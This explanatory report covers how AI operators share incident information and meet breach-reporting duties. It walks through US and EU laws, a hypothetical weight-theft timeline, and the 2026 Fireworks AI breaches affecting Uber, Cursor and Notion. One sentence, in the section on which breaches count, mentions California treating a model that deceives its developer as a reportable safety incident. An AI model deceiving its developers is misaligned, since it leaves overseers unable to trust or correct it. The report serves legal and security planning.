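Companies that share incident information with rivals worry about breaching competition law. Two model developers may warn each other about a stolen key, but a discussion of how to respond could turn to prices, customers or release dates. The US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A written agenda and a lawyer at meetings usually keep the discussion to that information.

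Reputation is harder to protect by agreement. Denise Anderson, who leads the Health-ISAC, recalled that banks were at first reluctant to put their names to what they shared through the FS-ISAC, and that this discouraged others. The centre made sharing easier, and members shared more once they saw who else was doing it, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Anonymity helps a company start sharing, but it also prevents other companies from seeing an example that might persuade them to share. To balance the two, a centre can let members reveal their names only to one another.

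Contracts with customers may also forbid disclosure. A company that serves twenty hospitals could reveal which one an attacker reached just by describing the data. The company can agree in advance on a contract clause that lets it share attackers' addresses and methods, but not any customer's name or text.

Members also have an incentive to receive reports without contributing any. Suppose the hospital needs 20 staff hours to prepare its report, and the report saves each of 200 other members one hour. The other members save 200 hours in total, but the hospital saves none, and it would receive their reports even if it contributed nothing. A centre could require each member to contribute, but it might then receive many worthless reports. Reducing the work is more promising. If the centre accepts a phone call and its own analysts remove the names and write the STIX file, the hospital might spend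 one hour instead of 20.

Poor reports can also do harm. Pam Lindemoen of the retail and hospitality centre fears that automated sharing could send members so much irrelevant information that they stop trusting the source. She also worries that AI analysis could break the chain of custody, the record of where information came from and who has handled it. The hospital's report is much more useful if recipients can see which claims came from the hospital's logs and which a language model inferred.

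### Legal protection in December 2026

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes several of these legal obstacles. It lets companies share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with one another and with the federal government, and protects them from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules. It also exempts this sharing from antitrust law, shields what companies give the government from public-records requests, and limits how regulators may use it. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information they know isn't directly related to the threat. They generally have to use the channel run by the Department of Homeland Security to keep the liability protection when sharing with the government.

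As of 4 December 2026, these protections are in force but will expire on 11 December unless Congress renews them. The Act originally ran for ten years, to 30 September 2025, and has since lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the latest extension, which became law on 2 September.

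A longer renewal has support, but it is unclear how it would pass. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act to 2035 and add a definition of AI, and 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November asking them to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). On 3 December the Senate majority leader took the first procedural step towards a package that could combine the defence bill with more government funding, but he was still negotiating the text, according to Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*.

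The hospital can therefore share its report under the Act this week. The report would stay protected if the Act later lapsed, because the sunset clause preserves protection for actions taken before expiry. A company planning to join an automated exchange for several years has a harder decision, and its agreement should specify whether sharing stops, continues or needs a lawyer's approval during a lapse.

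The Act also protects only the sharing itself, and doesn't stop patients from suing over the weak security that let the intruder in. Its definition of an indicator covers methods, flaws and a description of what an attacker took, but may not cover a lesson about why nobody was available to read the alert. As American law, it can't excuse a company from European privacy rules.

ANCHOR-CI, a framework of councils that CISA set up in 2026 for government and infrastructure operators, does not replace the 2015 Act's protections. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes four types of council that exchange information and advise the Department of Homeland Security, for an initial two years. The law behind the framework lets the homeland security secretary exempt such councils from the usual federal rules on open meetings and records,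 which can keep a discussion of an unfixed weakness private. The exemption doesn't give members immunity from lawsuits or antitrust law, which only Congress can grant. If the 2015 Act lapses on 11 December, a company could still speak in a closed council meeting, but it would not have the Act's protection for what it shared there.

### Whether sharing works

Nobody appears to have published a measurement showing that sharing incident information between AI operators shortened an intrusion or prevented another. The evidence comes from individual cases and studies of ordinary cybersecurity.

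The LiteLLM compromise is the best example of incident sharing in AI infrastructure, because users' reports to PyPI protected every company that would have installed the malicious package later. No one knows how much longer the package would have stayed up without those reports, but at that day's rate, another hour would have added about 50,000 downloads. PyPI could remove the threat for everyone at once, which an ISAC usually can't do.

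Anderson gives an older example from the 2012 attacks on American banks, when Iran-linked hackers disabled a small Midwestern bank because it shared its name with a large one. Other members of the FS-ISAC sent staff to help it restart. The case shows the value of relationships between organisations, but it is little evidence about sharing indicators of compromise.

The security ratings company Bitsight found in 2024 that organisations took a median of about six months to fix flaws listed in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, compared with more than a year and a half for other flaws. Listing probably explains some of the difference, but listed flaws also tend to be more serious and get more press coverage, so the comparison can't show how much. Six months is also far too slow to stop an attacker who arrives in 13 hours.

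Research on shared indicators is less encouraging. *Helping Hands*, a 2022 paper by Xander Bouwman and colleagues, studied a volunteer group of more than 4,000 members that collected malicious web addresses during the COVID-19 pandemic. The group mostly gathered material from existing sources. Detection services already had more than half of the addresses on its blocklist, but only about a quarter of those related to the pandemic, the group's actual subject. A group that concentrates on what its members see first-hand may therefore add more than one that collects everything. The study didn't establish whether the information stopped any attacks.

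ISACs could collect better evidence with little effort by asking members what they did with each warning. Suppose the Health-ISAC sends the hospital's report to 200 members, 150 of them search their logs, and six find the intruder's address. If four of the six hadn't noticed anything before, the report led them to discover four intrusions, and they can tell from their logs how long the intruder had been inside. Prevented attacks are harder to count, because a blocked attempt leaves only a line in a firewall log. Members could at least report those lines as STIX sightings, with the time of each attempt and the time they received the warning.

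## Legal reporting duties and notice to customers

The hospital can choose what to tell its sector's information-sharing centre, but laws require some intrusions to be reported to a specified recipient by a specified deadline. Whether an intrusion must be reported depends mostly on disruption and lost data under European rules, and mostly on injury under the new American AI laws. Contracts also require customers to be told, and customers often need to know sooner than any authority because they have access keys to cancel.

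### Who must report what

Where the table gives both a sum and a percentage of turnover, the higher figure applies.

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | By when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
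| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, including hospitals, cloud providers and data centres | Significant incidents | National response team or authority | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later | Maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover for "essential" organisations, €7 million or 1.4% for "important" ones |
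| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Organisations that decide how personal data is used | Breaches likely to put people at risk | Data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk is high | 72 hours for the authority | Up to €10 million or 2% of turnover |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
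| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | Safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| CIRCIA, the US critical-infrastructure law | Organisations its final rule covers | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment | Subpoena, then court action |
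| US state breach laws | Businesses holding certain personal data | Theft of that data | The people affected, often also the attorney general | Varies. California and New York set 30 days for telling people | Varies |

CIRCIA's reporting deadlines don't apply until CISA's final rule takes effect. Congress passed the law in 2022, and CISA proposed a rule in April 2024. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule and then set a target of May 2026. A company should check the rule's status before relying on the 72-hour reporting deadline or ignoring it.

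The Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign it in 2025. Developers that haven't signed still have to report serious incidents without undue delay, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine any developer that fails to do so.

### Which breaches count

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A thief who copies model weights but doesn't use them causes none of these. But the Code's five-day reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches explicitly covers copying weights, so a developer that signed the Code should report the theft. A developer that didn't sign could argue that the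 Act doesn't require a report.

California's law treats unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The law also counts harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California could therefore receive a report of such deception before anyone is hurt, but not of stolen weights.

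New York's original bill would have covered a theft of weights that gave clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Amendments in 2026 brought the Act much closer to California's law, so it too probably excludes a theft that has injured nobody. The main difference is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

NIS2 covers incidents that cause or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. For cloud providers and some other digital services, EU rules from 2024 add any incident that exposes or could expose trade secrets, such as secret model weights. But lawyers first have to decide whether a laboratory that sells access to its model counts as a cloud provider, and national authorities may decide differently.

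Several of these laws set thresholds based on training compute or revenue. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, while the California and New York laws set their threshold at 10^26. California's penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller frontier developer must report but faces no fine under that law for failing to.

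In the hospital's gateway intrusion, the reporting duties depend partly on what the intruder accessed and where the hospital is. The hospital trained no frontier model, so the two state AI laws don't apply. If the intruder took only the model providers' keys, US health privacy law doesn't require notice either. If the intruder also read patients' details, the hospital generally must tell them within 60 days. CIRCIA might apply once its rule is in force, because CISA proposed to cover hospitals with 100 or more beds. A hospital in Lyon would come under NIS2 and would have to send an early warning within a day if the intrusion could severely disrupt care.

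### A theft discovered on a Monday morning

Suppose a large American laboratory serves its secret model from data centres in Virginia and Ireland. At 09:00 UTC on Monday 1 February 2027, its engineers confirm that someone copied the weights from the Irish cluster over the weekend. The laboratory has its European headquarters in Dublin, has signed the Code, and is treated by its lawyers as a cloud provider under NIS2. No injuries are known.

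The NIS2 and Code reporting periods start on Monday, when the laboratory becomes aware of the theft. The GDPR period starts at 14:00 on Tuesday, when investigators find that the intruder also copied conversations from the laboratory's own chat application, including some medical details. The laboratory is not reasonably certain that personal data has leaked until then.

| Due | Recipient | What to send |
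|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 February, 09:00 | Irish NIS2 authority | Early warning: a suspected crime, with possible effects in other countries |
| Thursday 4 February, 09:00 | Irish NIS2 authority | First assessment of severity, with any indicators of compromise |
| Thursday 4 February, 09:00 | CISA, if its rule is in force and covers the laboratory | First incident report |
| Friday 5 February, 14:00 | Irish data protection authority | Kinds of data, approximate number of people, likely consequences |
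| Saturday 6 February | AI Office | Initial report under the Code |
| Thursday 4 March | Irish NIS2 authority | Final report, or a progress report if the response continues |
| Thursday 4 March | Affected people in California and New York, if state law covers the data | Breach notice |
| Saturday 6 March | AI Office | Update, if the incident is still open |
| 60 days after the incident ends | AI Office | Final report under the Code |

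The laboratory should send the Code report on Friday, since few people will want to finish it on Saturday. It must also notify, without undue delay, the European users whose medical details leaked, so it can't wait until the American notices go out in March. Its contracts with business customers may require notice within 24 hours, in which case it would also have to notify them by Tuesday morning, the first deadline.

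The early warning doesn't have to state the cause of the incident, who was responsible or the number of victims, and GDPR lets an organisation supply information in phases. The laboratory can therefore leave the root cause and the full list of affected customers for later reports, but it can't delay preserving the logs, because every later report depends on them.

On these facts, the laboratory has no duty to report to California or New York under their AI laws. If it learned on Wednesday 10 February that someone had used the stolen model in an attack that injured a person, it would have until Saturday 13 February to report to New York and until Thursday 25 February to report to California. If the theft threatened other people with imminent death or serious injury, California law would require it to alert a suitable authority by Thursday 11 February. The laboratory would also need to report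 the injury to the AI Office.

One person should keep a dated list of confirmed facts and open questions, and every report should draw on it. Otherwise the laboratory may tell regulators in Dublin on Thursday that 2,000 people are affected, tell regulators in Brussels on Friday that 5,000 are, and then have to explain the difference.

### The Fireworks AI breaches

The October 2026 breaches at Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 companies, show how slowly news of a breach can reach the people whose data a supplier holds. Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October and later hired the security firm Palo Alto Networks to investigate (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). An intruder had used internal Fireworks credentials to read environment variables from customers' evaluation jobs. These variables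 included API keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). Fireworks has not said how the intruder obtained the credentials.

Fireworks' first bulletin reported no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or personal information. The later update, quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*, reported access to account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models". Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* reports that the stolen data also included payment histories, though Fireworks says it did not store card numbers.

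The second breach began on 23 October with a security incident at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day, an intruder used access from that incident to reach Fireworks' development machines and run a program that exposed more customer data. Fireworks detected this the same day. The intruder reached tens of thousands of files, some with customer data, according to an unnamed source in *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. Fireworks blamed a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models.

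Fireworks told Uber first, on 9 October, and Uber immediately cut its data connections. According to David's timeline, which is drawn from Uber's filings, the intruder had used the stolen credentials to read Uber's data on 7 October, a day after Fireworks discovered the misuse. A phone call to Uber on the evening of 6 October might have prevented that, if Fireworks already knew that the credentials gave access to Uber's data.

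Uber's alerts on the environment it shared with Fireworks did not go off because the intruder used the supplier's own credentials, according to UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*. Uber confirmed by 13 October that the intruder had accessed its data, and dated its letters to drivers 10 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Uber confirms hackers stole US drivers’ personal information in third-party breach*. The letters were dated 28 days after the confirmation and 32 days after the supplier's warning. California's 30-day limit starts when a business discovers the breach or is notified of it, though the business may take longer if it needs to determine the scope of the breach.

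Whittaker, in *Uber confirms hackers stole thousands of drivers’ license information in data breach*, found 7,870 affected people in filings from Massachusetts, South Carolina and Rhode Island, and a later filing in Oregon put the total at 149,346. State breach laws made these figures public. These laws usually cover driver's licence numbers, but they cover a chat transcript only if it contains a listed type of data.

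Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that the attacker used the key to copy records of coding sessions, found working credentials in them, and used those to enter Cursor's other tools. On 29 October the attacker put an altered copy of the Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users. The altered extension tried to install a back door on their machines. Cursor notified customers the next day, according to the Russian business site Инк.

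The public accounts don't include the date Fireworks warned Cursor about the key. Cancelling the key on 9 October would have cut off access to the bucket 20 days before the altered extension appeared, but the attacker may have already copied the contents. Although all three customers trace their losses to Fireworks, no public statement confirms that the same intruder caused them.

### What Notion learned, and when

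Notion, which makes note-taking and document software, heard from Fireworks on the evening of 2 November, nine days after the second intrusion. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says the dataset in question contained only synthetic test data. Notion still disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted its data at Fireworks on 4 November. On 6 November Fireworks said the intruder might have reached customer data, and two days later it confirmed the final dataset, which contained transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI assistant. Notion told affected customers on 9 November.

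Fewer than 1 per cent of Notion's workspaces were affected, and most of the transcripts contained no user or company names. But they did contain whatever people had typed. Notion found keys to its own service in some transcripts and revoked the keys on 11 November, according to Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026).

Fireworks had promised in its contract not to keep Notion's data. Notion says on its help page, quoted in KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026), that the investigation found Fireworks had retained data from the endpoints Notion used. Fireworks says in its update that its inference service keeps no data by default and was not affected. Both statements could be true if the endpoints Notion used had a different setting, but neither company has explained the discrepancy.

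KIberblick points out that a European company using Notion may have had to report the leak to an authority within 72 hours of learning of it. If it learned on 9 November, its deadline was 12 November, at least 16 days after the second intrusion began. European regulators generally count the customer's 72 hours from when its supplier informs it, so each extra company in the chain can delay the report to the authority by days without anyone missing the deadline.

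### What to put in the contract

GDPR requires a supplier that handles personal data for a customer to report a breach to it "without undue delay". It sets no number of hours, and it doesn't cover a stolen provider key that reveals nothing about anyone. A hospital or software company can fill both gaps with a clause such as this:

> The supplier will telephone the customer's security contact within 24 hours of having reason to suspect unauthorised access to the customer's data or credentials, or to a system that holds them. It will identify any credentials the customer should cancel and send an update every two days until the investigation ends. It will preserve the relevant logs and give the customer a copy of those concerning the customer's data within 72 hours. It will require the same of its own suppliers.

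The notice period starts when the supplier suspects unauthorized access, because confirming it takes too long. If the contract between Fireworks and Notion had required notice only of confirmed access to customer data, Fireworks could have waited until 8 November. The clause also covers systems that hold the data, so a supplier can't delay notice while it works out which files the intruder opened.

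Log access would have helped Uber most. Uber could not tell from its alerts whether it was seeing an intruder or Fireworks' own staff, but Fireworks' login records might have shown an unfamiliar machine or an odd hour. It is even better for the customer to receive such records continuously and compare them with its own. A supplier will reasonably refuse to share logs that reveal other customers, so it needs to separate each customer's records before an incident.

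The contract should specify a contact for incidents, because a message about the second Fireworks breach could easily have reached a general mailbox on a Saturday evening. It should list a role and a phone number that someone always answers, since a named employee may leave. Both sides should test the numbers by calling them twice a year. The contact also needs the authority to cancel keys without waiting for a manager.

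The duty to pass notice on reduces the total delay when a breach affects a chain of companies. In the second Fireworks breach, notice might have had to pass from the cloud provider to Fireworks, then to Notion, and then to Notion's customers. Those customers would hear after nine days if each company took 72 hours, or after three days if each took 24 hours.

Small customers usually have to accept a supplier's standard terms, but they can still control what they hand over. For example, they can issue a key that works only from the supplier's network addresses and that they can cancel themselves. They can also stop using a supplier that performs badly. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, an analytics company, after a breach there, and raised its security requirements for all its suppliers. Ending a contract protects future data but can't recover stolen data. Notion's experience with the no-retention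 promise is a reason to test a supplier's claims during the contract.

### Should the deadlines be shorter and the duties wider?

Stolen keys are the best argument for short deadlines, because a thief can use a key within minutes and its owner may be the only one able to cancel it. Early reports also let an authority connect incidents that look separate to the victims. KIberblick cites Wiz's analysis of a wave of attacks on AI development platforms in October. A national authority that heard from several of those platforms in the same week could have warned the others, while a reporter reading public notices would have had to wait until November.

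There is an equally practical case for requiring companies to report stolen weights even when no one has been hurt. Before anyone is hurt, the authorities can still look for the copy, warn likely targets and ask other laboratories whether they have seen the same intruder. If they first hear of the theft 15 days after a death, it is too late for most of this. The injury condition does spare California from reports of minor unauthorized access by employees, but the law could also avoid those by requiring a report only when someone outside the company has probably obtained a usable copy of the weights.

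Early notices helped Uber, which cut its connections the day it was told, and Notion, which did so overnight. Companies object that early reports are often wrong, and Fireworks' first bulletin supports that objection. Customers who read that there was no evidence of access to their datasets may have stopped worrying too soon. Notion was also told at first that only test data had leaked. The problem was more that these first messages were too reassuring than that they were sent early. A supplier that has checked only its secret store can say so and list the systems it hasn't examined.

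Duplicate reports are a more serious problem. The laboratory in the Monday example would send up to five reports to four authorities by Saturday, as well as notices to its customers. If it had no European establishment, it would have to notify the data protection authority of every EU country where affected people live, which could mean more than 20 further reports. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal incident-reporting requirements in force, run by 22 agencies. The lawyers who fill in the forms have to get the facts from the engineers who are trying to remove the intruder.

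Several proposals would reduce this work without delaying the first warning:

- In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under NIS2, GDPR and several other laws. A company would submit its information once, and the system would pass it to the right authorities.
- The Department of Homeland Security recommended common definitions, deadlines and a model form for federal agencies. CIRCIA also lets CISA accept a substantially similar report to another agency, if the two have an agreement to share it.
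- California's law lets the state designate equivalent federal rules, so that a developer could meet its incident-reporting duty by following those.

A shared form wouldn't settle what counts as an incident, so the laboratory would still need to check each definition. The proposals also leave out customers, although customers are usually the ones who can cancel a stolen key.

The Commission also proposed extending the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours and limiting reports to breaches that pose a high risk. The extra day would probably make reports to authorities more accurate and do little harm, because an authority seldom stops an intrusion in its first four days. A 96-hour deadline in supplier contracts would be much more harmful. If each of the three handovers in the Fireworks chain took 96 hours, the last customers would remain uninformed for 12 days. Legislators who relax the deadline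 for reporting to authorities therefore have good reason to set a separate, shorter one for warning customers about stolen credentials.
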